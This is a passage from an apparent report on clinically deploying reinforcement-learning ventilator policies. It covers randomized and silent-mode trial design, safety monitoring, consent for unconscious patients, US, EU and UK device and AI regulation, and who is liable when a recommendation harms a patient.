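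Staff have to see the advice, so they know which group a patient is in. This can affect even an outcome that looks objective, such as time on the ventilator, because a doctor who believes in the software may take patients who are assigned to it off a day earlier. In REALVENT, the people who assess the outcomes don't know the groups, but this doesn't prevent bias in decisions made at the bedside. Using the same written weaning protocol for both groups would limit the problem.

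For a fair comparison, investigators should also count events the same way in both groups. If they look for low blood pressure only in the hour after an alert, they will find none in the control group, which gets no alerts. They should instead count every episode in both groups. The timing of an episode can then help them judge whether a particular recommendation caused it.

An independent committee usually reviews the safety results during a trial. REALVENT's committee will do so when 30% of patients have enrolled and again at 50%, and may recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial if it sees signs of harm. At the second review, each group will have about 52 patients. If 23 have died with the software and 16 without, the difference could easily be chance. The committee can't wait for certainty about deaths, so it also needs to look at earlier signs of harm, such as falls in blood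 pressure after PEEP increases.

Reviewing a trial's results repeatedly makes it more likely that a chance difference will stop the trial. If a committee checks the results five times and stops whenever a difference reaches the usual 5% significance level, a treatment with no effect has about a 14% chance of looking effective or harmful at some point. Investigators therefore require much stronger evidence to stop early for benefit. They can reasonably stop for harm on weaker evidence than for benefit, because turning the software off returns patients to usual care.

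Some faults should stop the software without a statistical test. If it shows one patient's recommendation on another patient's screen, the investigators should suspend it everywhere until they find the cause. Staff could switch it off for a single patient if that patient's mean arterial pressure drops below a set level after they follow its advice. REALVENT already lets the treating team suspend alerts that are unsafe or no longer appropriate.

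### Consent when the patient is unconscious

Most patients on a ventilator can't consent to take part in a study. In the IntelliLung study, a legal representative or a consultant physician consents for them, depending on national rules, even though the software has no influence on treatment. The British rules for XP1 were looser. The study required no patient consent but excluded anyone who had opted out of research use of their data, according to the registry entry as Syfrah reproduces it. Either approach is defensible for a silent study, where the main risk is to privacy.

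Because participation adds no medical risk, Theilen and colleagues can include pregnant patients and others whom trials usually leave out. The software may behave differently for these patients, and it is better to find out before anyone follows its advice.

*Transforming sepsis management* argues that silent testing complicates consent and *equipoise* (the genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better that makes randomization acceptable), because the hidden output might have been useful. For a ventilator policy, this objection is weak at the start, when nobody knows whether the advice helps or harms, but it gets stronger as evidence of benefit accumulates. By that point, researchers should be running a trial in which clinicians see the advice, or have finished one.

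Once the advice can affect treatment, the family needs to know more. In REALVENT, a doctor explains the trial to the next of kin, who must sign within 24 hours of the start of ventilation. For a learned policy, the doctor should explain that a computer program derived its advice from old records, that a clinician decides whether to follow it, and that nobody has yet shown that it helps.

If investigators wait for written consent before enrolling a patient and it takes 12 hours, a policy that advises every four hours misses its first three decisions, at a time when the patient may be changing fastest. Investigators can instead enroll patients at once and ask for consent afterward, as in ACTiVE, but that trial lost about a fifth of its patients, mostly because written consent never came. If families are harder to reach after a death, patients who died will be more likely to be missing from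 the analysis, and the trial may underestimate harm. The ethics committee should therefore decide in advance whether investigators may count deaths among patients whose families never replied.

When a trial randomizes whole units, a family can't choose the group, because the patient is already in one of the units. The family can still ask staff not to use the software's advice for that patient, so the unit needs a way to switch the software off for one bed.

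## What regulators in the US, the EU and the UK require

Even with a good trial result, a company usually needs a regulator, or a government-approved testing organization, to accept a ventilator policy for a particular *intended use* before selling it. The intended use is the maker's statement of what a device is for, who uses it and on which patients. The same trained policy can therefore face different rules depending on whether it lists options on a screen or changes the ventilator's settings itself.

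As of December 2026, no regulator seems to have authorized a ventilator policy trained by reinforcement learning. The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorized, but this is harder to confirm in Europe, where many separate testing organizations issue certificates. Hospitals already use closed-loop ventilators such as INTELLiVENT-ASV, but these follow programmed rules, so their use doesn't establish how a regulator would treat a learned policy. Anyone planning to sell a learned policy has to infer much of what regulators would require from rules written with other products in mind.

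### Four conditions for an exemption in the US

In 2016, Congress removed decision-support software that meets four conditions from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets those conditions. The current version, dated January 29, isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it risks a dispute with FDA, which enforces the law.

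A program would probably fail all four conditions if it continuously read the invented patient's oxygen saturation and airway pressures, combined them with her blood results, and displayed "PEEP 12" at 08:00.

Under Criterion 1, exempt software may not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or a "pattern or signal" from equipment that measures the body. The FDA counts multiple, sequential or repeated measurements as a pattern, so software that analyzes streaming data does not meet the criterion. Reading oxygen saturation less often might not be enough, because the FDA's examples of patterns include hourly saturation and heart rate from a patient's record, and repeated blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours. The agency does accept a single blood pressure reading and a daily blood panel that software uses to suggest several intravenous fluids. It acknowledges a continuum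 between these cases, and a program that reads a ventilated patient's data every four hours is probably closer to the hourly example than to the daily one.

Criterion 2 requires the software to use medical information whose relevance to patient care is supported by well-understood and accepted sources. A single blood gas result qualifies, but the agency's examples treat repeated readings as failing this criterion as well. An individual input could also cause a learned policy to fail. In one of the agency's examples, a program that estimates heart risk loses its lenient treatment if it adds genetic data with no established relevance to its recommendation. VentAI's second most influential measurement was a blood clotting test, and a reviewer could similarly ask what established reason there is for clotting to affect the PEEP setting.

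Under Criterion 3, the software may give a clinician a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not a specific treatment output or directive, and "PEEP 12" looks like one. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It would be hard to argue that only one PEEP setting is appropriate, since neither the American nor the European guideline recommends a specific value.

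Two law firms disagree about this allowance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* concludes that software that gives a single recommendation can now be exempt, while Covington argues that FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the law and has only chosen not to enforce it. FDA staff settled the matter at a public meeting in March, where they said that such software still fails criterion 3 (meeting transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The distinction matters to companies because FDA could start enforcing the law without any change to it. Covington also notes that the guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

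Criterion 4 requires that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet this criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time for that review. For example, a patient with an oxygen saturation of 86% needs a decision within minutes. But FDA staff explained at the March meeting that use in intensive care doesn't by itself make software a device, and some software that predicts harm within 24 hours may still meet the criterion. Covington notes that the agency hasn't defined when a decision becomes time-critical.

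This condition concerns information as well as time. The agency recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, which data they used and what clinical studies found. The screen should also show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The guidance gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It was trained on 100,000 cases and its users aren't in a hurry, but it still counts as a device because doctors can't see which information it considers, how independent the test data were, or which variables influenced the result. A ventilator program with a label that reads only "trained on 10,057 intensive-care stays" would fail this condition for the same reasons.

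Agency staff said that even a large language model could pass if it enabled independent review, so complexity alone doesn't rule software out. But a company could disclose everything about a Q-learning policy and a doctor still couldn't work out why the policy assigns a higher value to a PEEP of 12 than to a PEEP of 10. The guidance doesn't make clear whether disclosure would be enough in that case.

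### Redesigning the program to qualify

A company could change the program to avoid device regulation. The assessments below are inferences from the agency's examples, which include no ventilator recommender.

| Version of the program | Conditions it probably fails | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Reads saturation continuously and displays "PEEP 12" | All four | Device |
| Reads saturation continuously and ranks PEEPs of 10, 12 and 14 | Criteria 1, 2 and 4 | Device |
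| Uses one blood gas result from the morning round and ranks three PEEPs for a stable patient | Perhaps criterion 4 | Unclear |
| Uses the same result to show the matching row of the ARDS Network table | None, if the decision isn't urgent | Exempt |
| Sends the chosen PEEP to the ventilator after a clinician confirms it | The exemption covers recommendations, not control of a ventilator | Device |

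Some of these changes could make the program worse. A program limited to one reading at 16:00 would receive the invented patient's low blood pressure but not the fall since noon, which suggests the higher PEEP may be to blame. Replacing a single recommendation with several options would satisfy criterion 3, but in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw several options did no better than those with no advice. An exempt program isn't necessarily safer, so a hospital should ask for the same evidence whether or not a program is exempt.

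A company that is unsure can ask the agency for a formal determination through a 513(g) request, or get staff feedback on the design through a *Q-Submission* before it applies. Asking early costs less than redesigning a finished product.

### The objection about a 2004 paper

The FDA justifies its position on urgent decisions by citing automation bias, which it believes gets stronger when people have to act quickly. Cooley objects that the agency cites only one source, a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute, published before smartphones were common. The firm adds that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work.

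The citation offers little support, but newer evidence for automation bias itself is strong, including the mammogram experiment with planted errors. Cooley's objection is stronger against the narrower claim that urgency makes the bias worse, because the experiments on radiologists and physicians described earlier didn't compare rushed and unrushed users.

But the agency can defend its conclusion without that claim, because Congress made independent review a condition of the exemption. A doctor, biased or not, can't review how a company trained and tested a policy with only two minutes to act. Covington makes the better criticism that companies can't tell how much time is enough.

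### What changes once software is a device

Device status means the company usually has to submit evidence before selling the product. In a *510(k)* notification, the company shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A *De Novo* request covers new kinds of products with low to moderate risk, and *premarket approval* is for the riskiest products. A 510(k) would be difficult for a learned ventilator policy because there seems to be no similar product for comparison, so one of the other two routes is more likely. One precedent from hospital care is Sepsis ImmunoScore, for which the FDA granted a De Novo request in 2024, but it only estimates a patient's risk of sepsis and doesn't choose a treatment.

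The FDA's general guidance on AI-enabled devices has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. Companies can already use a predetermined change control plan to ask the FDA to approve specified updates to a policy in advance.

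The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices. The paper probably wouldn't cover a policy that selects ventilator settings, which isn't generative AI in the usual sense, but the paper's approach to risk is relevant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes two scales: how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants it refined. A wrong ventilator setting can be serious however independently the software acts, so a company can lower the risk mainly by giving the software less independence.

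### Closed loops under the 2023 guidance

If the software adjusts the ventilator directly, FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) applies instead. It covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust treatment in response. FDA's examples include ventilators that adjust FiO2 and PEEP according to oxygen saturation. Like the decision-support guidance, it makes nonbinding recommendations.

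The agency asks makers to look for three kinds of hazard. Some come from patients, who respond differently to the same setting and may be receiving other treatments that change their response. Some arise where the device departs from ordinary care, for instance if it uses a single measurement when clinicians would assess the whole patient. Others come from equipment, such as a noisy sensor, a delayed reading or a lost connection. The invented patient's cold finger is an equipment hazard, and the agency asks makers to establish how well a finger reading reflects the oxygen in arterial blood.

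The remaining hazards come from users, who may watch the patient less closely, trust the device too much or lose the skill to take over. A closed loop can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose a ventilator keeps a patient's saturation at 93% overnight by raising FiO2 from 40% to 80%. The saturation alarm stays silent although her lungs are getting worse. The FDA therefore recommends showing not only the measurement that the device controls but also current and past treatment levels, with alarms where necessary.

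A *fallback mode* is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. In the agency's example, a drug pump that loses its sensor keeps delivering the drug at a predetermined rate, tells staff why it switched, and gives them the information they need to take over. Choosing a fallback setting for a ventilator is hard. If the software has just raised PEEP to 16 because of a false reading, holding the last setting preserves the mistake. Returning to the last setting a clinician approved might be safer in that case, but could be dangerous for a patient who needed the increase.

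The guidance also recommends limits on how much treatment the device delivers and how fast that amount changes, and a log detailed enough to find the cause of an accident. It treats a change in the timing of decisions as a possible hazard. If a device uses a drug-adjustment table from a study that applied it hourly, but applies it more often, the maker should consider whether the faster pace affects safety. By the same reasoning, a company that trained a policy on four-hour steps shouldn't run it every ten minutes without new tests.

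### Simulation and human-factors testing

No trial can include every combination of patient and fault, so the FDA accepts computer models to supplement, and sometimes replace, animal and clinical studies. A computer can simulate both the patient and the device, or engineers can connect the real device to a simulated patient. The second method, called *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, can reveal delays and mechanical limits that a purely virtual test would miss.

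Makers have to show that the simulated patient is good enough for the purpose. The agency wants them to compare the simulation's predictions with data they didn't use to build it, and to test how much the results depend on uncertain assumptions. The agency also notes that the model used to design a controller will generally differ from the one used to evaluate it, a separation that matters for any policy trained in a simulator. The 98 digital twins of Yu and colleagues would be a start, but a company would also need to simulate problems such as cold fingers and slipped tubes.

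*Human-factors testing* examines how people use a device. If the instructions rely on staff to recognize a dangerous situation and step in, the FDA expects test results showing that this works. A company therefore can't treat the statement "the clinician remains responsible for monitoring" as a safeguard by itself. The agency adds that some errors may appear only in real clinical use, and suggests letting staff experience automation failures during training. The simulated sepsis ward is close to the kind of test required, although a closed-loop version would have to measure whether physicians notice a change the ventilator has already made.

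The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and refers manufacturers to the Q-Submission process. It does call for them to describe the model, how they trained it, how they divided the data, and whether the patients in the data resemble the device's intended patients. It doesn't specify device classes or clinical trial designs.

The guidance also recommends assessing a controller by how quickly and steadily it brings a measurement to a target, which doesn't suit a policy designed to increase ventilator-free days. The recommended tests could show that such a policy fails safely, but the company would still need other evidence that the policy's choices help patients.

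A confirm-to-apply system isn't quite a closed loop in this sense, because a person approves each change. But the agency recognizes that devices can involve users to varying degrees, and a confirm-to-apply system has many of the same hazards as a closed loop. Its maker should expect questions about both the connection to the ventilator and the clinician's review.

### Device classes in the European Union

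The EU's Medical Device Regulation treats software as a device if the company intends it to guide the treatment of individual patients. The regulation has no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. For software in class IIa or above, a *notified body*, an independent organization designated by a member state, must assess the product or the company's quality system before the software goes on sale.

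Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for treatment decisions in class IIa by default. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The wrong PEEP can kill a patient whose circulation is failing, so on a plain reading, even a ventilator policy that only advises clinicians belongs in class III.

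A company might argue that its advisory policy belongs in class IIb. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group distinguishes software that treats or diagnoses from software that "drives clinical management", and assigns the latter to class IIb in critical situations. An advisory policy could fit the latter description, but this depends heavily on how its maker words the intended use, so a hospital should ask for the notified body's reasoning as well as the class on the certificate.

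Software that drives a device or influences its use belongs in the same class as that device, and intensive-care ventilators are usually in class IIb. When several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class. Requiring a clinician to confirm each change therefore doesn't lower the software's class, and Rule 11 may still raise it to class III.

Rule 22 puts treatment devices in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how they manage the patient, and it gives closed-loop systems as an example. The rule makes no exception for supervision by a clinician, so on this reading a learned closed-loop controller would be in class III with or without that supervision.

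### Clinical evaluation

Every device needs a *clinical evaluation*, in which the maker collects and assesses evidence that it works as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For class III devices, the regulation normally also requires a clinical investigation, a test of the device on people. The maker may be exempt if, for example, it can rely on data from an equivalent device. INTELLiVENT-ASV is unlikely to qualify as equivalent, because the regulation requires equivalent devices to have similar software algorithms.

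The regulation defines clinical data as information from the use of a device. An off-policy estimate such as VentAI's doesn't fit that definition, so it seems unlikely to count as evidence of clinical benefit. This is an inference, since the regulation doesn't mention off-policy evaluation. The regulation also doesn't require a randomized trial.

A hospital that builds its own policy may avoid the full procedure, because the regulation lets health institutions make and use devices in-house if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs at the appropriate level. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must document it and review experience with its use. The hospital can't transfer the device to another legal entity, so a university hospital couldn't pass its ventilator policy to a neighboring hospital under this exemption.

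### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. A ventilator policy sold in the EU would therefore count as high-risk at every authority level from advisory upward.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. For a ventilator, a safe state has to include continued ventilation, so the button should stop only the policy.

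The article requires oversight measures to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't ban closed loops or require a person to approve every output. It requires two people to verify results from certain biometric identification systems, but no such rule exists for medical devices. A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

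The EU AI Act sets no minimum review time, no maximum number of patients per reviewer and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could provide an override button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, and clinicians might still accept nearly every recommendation. The Act's requirement that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" should prevent this. A notified body could reasonably ask for tests in which clinicians are given wrong recommendations, but this is an interpretation, and it is not yet clear how strictly notified bodies will apply the requirement to treatment software.

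### When the AI Act's duties begin

The duties aren't in force yet. Lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that also simplifies the rules and reduces double regulation, according to Wery's *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on July 27, and the new starting dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring. The later one, a year after the original date, applies to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. In the meantime,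 ventilator software is still regulated under the Medical Device Regulation.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, may never apply directly to medical devices. The European Commission has proposed a reform of device law, which Trevino identifies in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* as COM(2025) 1023 of December 16, 2025. It would loosen classification rules for certain devices, end fixed five-year recertification, and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. After that move, the requirements would no longer apply directly, but the Commission would have to take them into account when it writes further rules under device law.

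TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September that this would let a whole sector leave the AI Act. The association represents German testing organizations, which have a commercial interest in more testing, but it describes the legal effect fairly. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has largely retained the Commission's proposal. On December 8, the Council adopted its own position, which TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticizes for reducing independent testing and weakening AI safety requirements.

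The reform will not become law until Parliament and the Council agree on a text. For now, a company should plan for Article 14 to apply from August 2028. Meeting its requirements would be useful even if the reform removed the direct obligation, because a notified body can also ask under existing device law how the manufacturer has reduced the risk of errors in use.

### The United Kingdom and the AI Airlock

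The UK has no law comparable to the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software in Great Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. Northern Ireland follows the EU's current device rules.

Under Great Britain's older rules, some advisory programs can fall into class I, for which the maker declares compliance without an outside assessment, although software that monitors vital functions belongs in a higher class. Software that directly influences an intensive-care ventilator is in class IIb. The older rules have no equivalent of Rule 22, so a closed-loop controller could be in class IIb in Great Britain and class III in the EU and Northern Ireland. The MHRA has said it intends to move much medical software into higher classes.

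A company can also sell a device in Great Britain with the EU's CE mark, until at least mid-2030 if the device meets the current EU regulation. A maker with an EU certificate for a ventilator policy would therefore not need a separate British assessment before selling it there. To test an unmarked device on British patients, the maker generally has to notify the MHRA at least 60 days beforehand, and the test can't begin if the agency objects.

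The AI Airlock is the MHRA's *regulatory sandbox*, a program in which companies and regulators work through difficult questions about AI devices before the rules are settled. It began in 2024 with a pilot of a few products, including software for radiology reports and for predicting risk in chronic lung disease. None of the pilot products chose ventilator settings. A company that takes part must still meet the ordinary device rules before selling its product.

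A ventilator policy would be a good candidate for the program, because the MHRA has no established way to judge recommendations when the right answer isn't known. A company could use the program to agree on what a silent-mode study should show, or how to test clinicians' review, before paying for a large trial. The rules may also change, since the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework.

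### Evidence for each authority level

In the table, "stated" means that a law or official guidance requires or recommends the evidence; the FDA entries are recommendations. "Inferred" means that no law or guidance specifically requires or recommends it, but a learned ventilator policy would be hard to justify without it. The AI Act entries are based on the assumption that the Act's duties will apply to medical devices from August 2028.

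| Evidence | Advisory | Confirm-to-apply | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of inputs, training data and known limits | Stated (FDA, for the exemption; AI Act) | Stated (AI Act) | Stated (FDA, AI Act) |
| Off-policy evaluation with effective sample sizes | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Silent-mode results on live data | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Clinical evaluation of benefits and risks | Stated (EU, UK) | Stated (EU, UK) | Stated (EU, UK) |
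| Clinical investigation on patients | Stated if class III, with exceptions (EU) | Stated if class III, with exceptions (EU) | Stated, with exceptions (EU) |
| Randomized trial that reports deaths separately | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Tests of whether clinicians catch unsafe output | Inferred from Article 14 | Inferred from Article 14 | Stated if safety depends on clinicians stepping in (FDA) |
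| Tests that the ventilator applies the intended setting | Not applicable | Inferred, including that old requests expire | Stated (FDA) |
| Tests of limits, alarms and fallback when sensors fail | Inferred for limits and missing data | Inferred | Stated (FDA) |
| Simulation of varied patients and faults | Inferred | Inferred | Stated as one option (FDA) |

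## Who answers for harm

A regulator's authorization lets a company sell a ventilator policy, but it doesn't settle who is liable if a patient is harmed. No court seems to have ruled on a learned treatment policy, so lawyers have to reason from the general rules of medical negligence and product liability.

### What an injured patient has to prove

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor didn't treat her as a reasonably careful doctor would have, and that this injured her. A jury often decides after hearing experts for each side. Courts traditionally judged care by what doctors customarily do. In May 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, approved a summary that relies less on custom and more on reasonable care (Medical Economics, 2025). This may help a doctor who had good reasons for an unusual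 ventilator setting.

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer answers for its employees' negligence, so a hospital usually pays when a doctor it employs is at fault. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to train staff. Price (2017) argues in *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine* that hospitals are poorly placed to judge whether an opaque algorithm is accurate. He would still require them to check the developer's expertise and whether an independent party has validated the product.

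An American patient who sues the maker generally has to prove that the product's design or warnings were defective. Courts disagree about whether software sold without hardware counts as a product. Under a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, FDA premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device should have had a different design or warning, while 510(k) clearance generally doesn't.

In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and expectations are especially high for life-sustaining medical devices. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed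 on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial software update can count as a new product. National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was careless.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because nobody saw how the patient would have done at another setting. In the ARDS Network trial, 39.8% of patients given larger breaths died, 8.8 percentage points more than among those given smaller breaths. If the larger breaths saved nobody, they caused about 22% of the deaths in that group. A family suing over one of those deaths would usually have to show that the breath size more likely than not caused it, and 22% is well short of that. Some American states allow damages for a lost chance of survival, but many don't.

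It is much easier to link a collapse in blood pressure to a PEEP increase minutes earlier than to link a slightly higher death rate across thousands of patients to a learned policy. Lawsuits will therefore catch the sudden, visible harm far better.

### Four outcomes of one recommendation

Suppose an advisory program recommends raising the patient's PEEP from 8 to 12. The advice may be right or wrong for her, and the doctor may follow or refuse it.

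A patient can still come to harm when the software's advice is right and the doctor follows it. Suppose her oxygen saturation improves, but an hour later a weak spot in her lung gives way and air leaks into her chest. Nobody is likely to owe her compensation for the leak itself, in the US or the EU, because the setting was a reasonable choice and a known complication of good treatment doesn't make the software defective. The doctor could still be liable for failing to notice the leak, and the hospital for having too few nurses to answer the alarm.

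Suppose the software's advice is right, but the doctor rejects it. The patient's oxygen saturation stays at 86%, and her heart stops. The doctor's liability depends on whether a careful doctor would have acted on a saturation of 86%, and most would have, even without the software. The hospital would normally pay for its doctor's negligence. The software's maker would probably owe nothing, unless the program had given so much bad advice that the doctor had good reason to stop reading it.

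A recommendation the doctor refused could still hurt the doctor's defense. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical cases. In every version of one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when AI had found it.

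The most complicated case is when the doctor follows wrong advice. If the oxygen saturation reading of 86% is false because the patient's finger is cold, and she is short of fluid, raising PEEP makes her blood pressure collapse. The doctor is at fault if a careful doctor would have noticed the weak pulse signal. The hospital would pay the damages, and might also be at fault if it bought the program without asking for independent validation.

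Her lawyer could also argue that the maker should have made the program check signal quality. In the US, the maker might reply that it told doctors in the manual to check it, because a device maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. That reply would be weaker under the EU directive, under which warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Makers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including mistakes caused by a lack of concentration, which seems to cover a tired doctor who taps "confirm" without checking the sensor.

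In the EU, the maker owes the patient full compensation even if the doctor was also careless, though national law may let it recover a share from others. The maker can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defense. That defense would be hard to use for confounding or a faulty finger sensor, since researchers have written about both for years.

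Finally, the doctor may feel the patient's cold hand, move the sensor to her ear, read 94% and refuse the wrong advice. The patient isn't harmed, so she has no claim. But if the hospital logs ten such refusals and does nothing, and an eleventh patient is harmed, her lawyer can argue that the hospital knew about the fault. The lawyer can argue the same about the maker if the hospital reported the refusals to it. Under the EU directive, if the defect comes from a missing safety update, a maker that controls the software's updates can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when sold.

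### Whether liability discourages unusual advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that American law may push doctors toward standard care even when software recommends a better treatment. Doctors who give standard care have a good defense if the patient is harmed, but those who depart from it on a computer's advice may not. The legally safest way to use AI is therefore to confirm what doctors already do, according to Radiology Business' *How radiologists can avoid malpractice lawsuits when using AI*. The law may change, however. Price and colleagues, quoted by HealthExec, expect AI advice to become a defense for nonstandard care well before doctors become liable for rejecting that advice.

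The strength of this pressure depends on the ventilator setting. A doctor who accepts a recommended tidal volume of 10 ml/kg is clearly exposed to liability, because that is above the range in the guidelines. The guidelines give no value for PEEP, so a doctor who accepts 12 instead of 10 has hardly departed from standard care.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors judge doctors' use of AI advice. In March 2020, they recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analyzed the answers of the 1,356 who passed the comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or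 rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

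| Participants | Accepted standard dose | Accepted nonstandard dose | Rejected nonstandard dose | Rejected standard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults (2020) | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults (2023) | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

In 2020, doctors who rejected the nonstandard 4,500 mg dose and gave the usual one were rated lower than doctors who accepted it, so standard care was not all that mattered. In the later samples, the two choices were rated about equally. Refusing unusual advice therefore gave doctors no extra protection in any sample, contrary to what Price and colleagues feared.

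Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that the American pattern appeared again, but it was much weaker. The benefit of accepting standard advice rather than rejecting it fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two studies worded the question a little differently, so attitudes may not have changed that much.

The ratings also differ from verdicts because participants heard no opposing experts. All of them judged the same cancer case, which is very different from an overnight ventilator decision. Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so they can't show whether having the software raises or lowers liability overall.

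Every patient in these stories was harmed after the doctor either accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. Participants were often more forgiving of the doctors who accepted the advice. That is a bad incentive for clinicians whose job is to catch the software's errors, and it adds to automation bias.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, 21 of 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI tool. This worry may fade with experience. Radiologists interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a 2026 study in Britain's National Health Service, were wary of disagreeing with a chest X-ray program at first but soon became comfortable overriding it.

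### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb legal blame for software they didn't design and can't fully understand.

Their argument depends on how lawsuits work in England as well as on fairness. A patient who sues the maker has to prove a defect, which requires expensive experts. Suing the doctor requires less evidence, and the doctor's employer can afford to pay. The doctor may ask the maker to contribute, but must first show that the maker is also liable. The maker may also have excluded such claims by contract. English product liability law dates from 1987 and may not cover software supplied without hardware.

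Vicarious liability spares the doctor from paying damages, but the court still has to find that the doctor was at fault. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in incidents that harm patients can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and that it is hard to learn from an error nobody can explain. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that a developer who is never liable for bad advice has little reason to improve a product beyond what makes it profitable.

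The main reply is that clinicians who keep the final decision should also keep responsibility for it. They are free to refuse a recommendation, and a doctor at the bedside may be the only person who can notice that the patient's hand is cold. Doctors might check less carefully if someone else were always held responsible. They also already answer for decisions based on tools they can't explain in detail, such as automated ECG readings.

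This reply is convincing for the cold hand, which a careful doctor could have found, but much less so if the policy has learned to keep PEEP too low because the sickest patients in its records received high PEEP. Even a careful doctor can't discover that error at the bedside, but the maker could have looked for it before selling the product.

In principle, negligence law already separates errors a doctor could have caught from those they could not, because a doctor is liable only for falling below reasonable care. The disagreement is about how this works in practice. Lawton and colleagues expect patients to sue whoever is easiest to sue, and a jury may not recognize the difference between the two kinds of error.

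One proposal is for software to show the predicted effects of several treatments instead of recommending one, so that the clinician makes a real decision. For ventilators, this approach could make things worse, because confounding would distort the predictions too, and the clinician would be answerable for a decision based on misleading numbers.

### What Europe changed and what it withdrew

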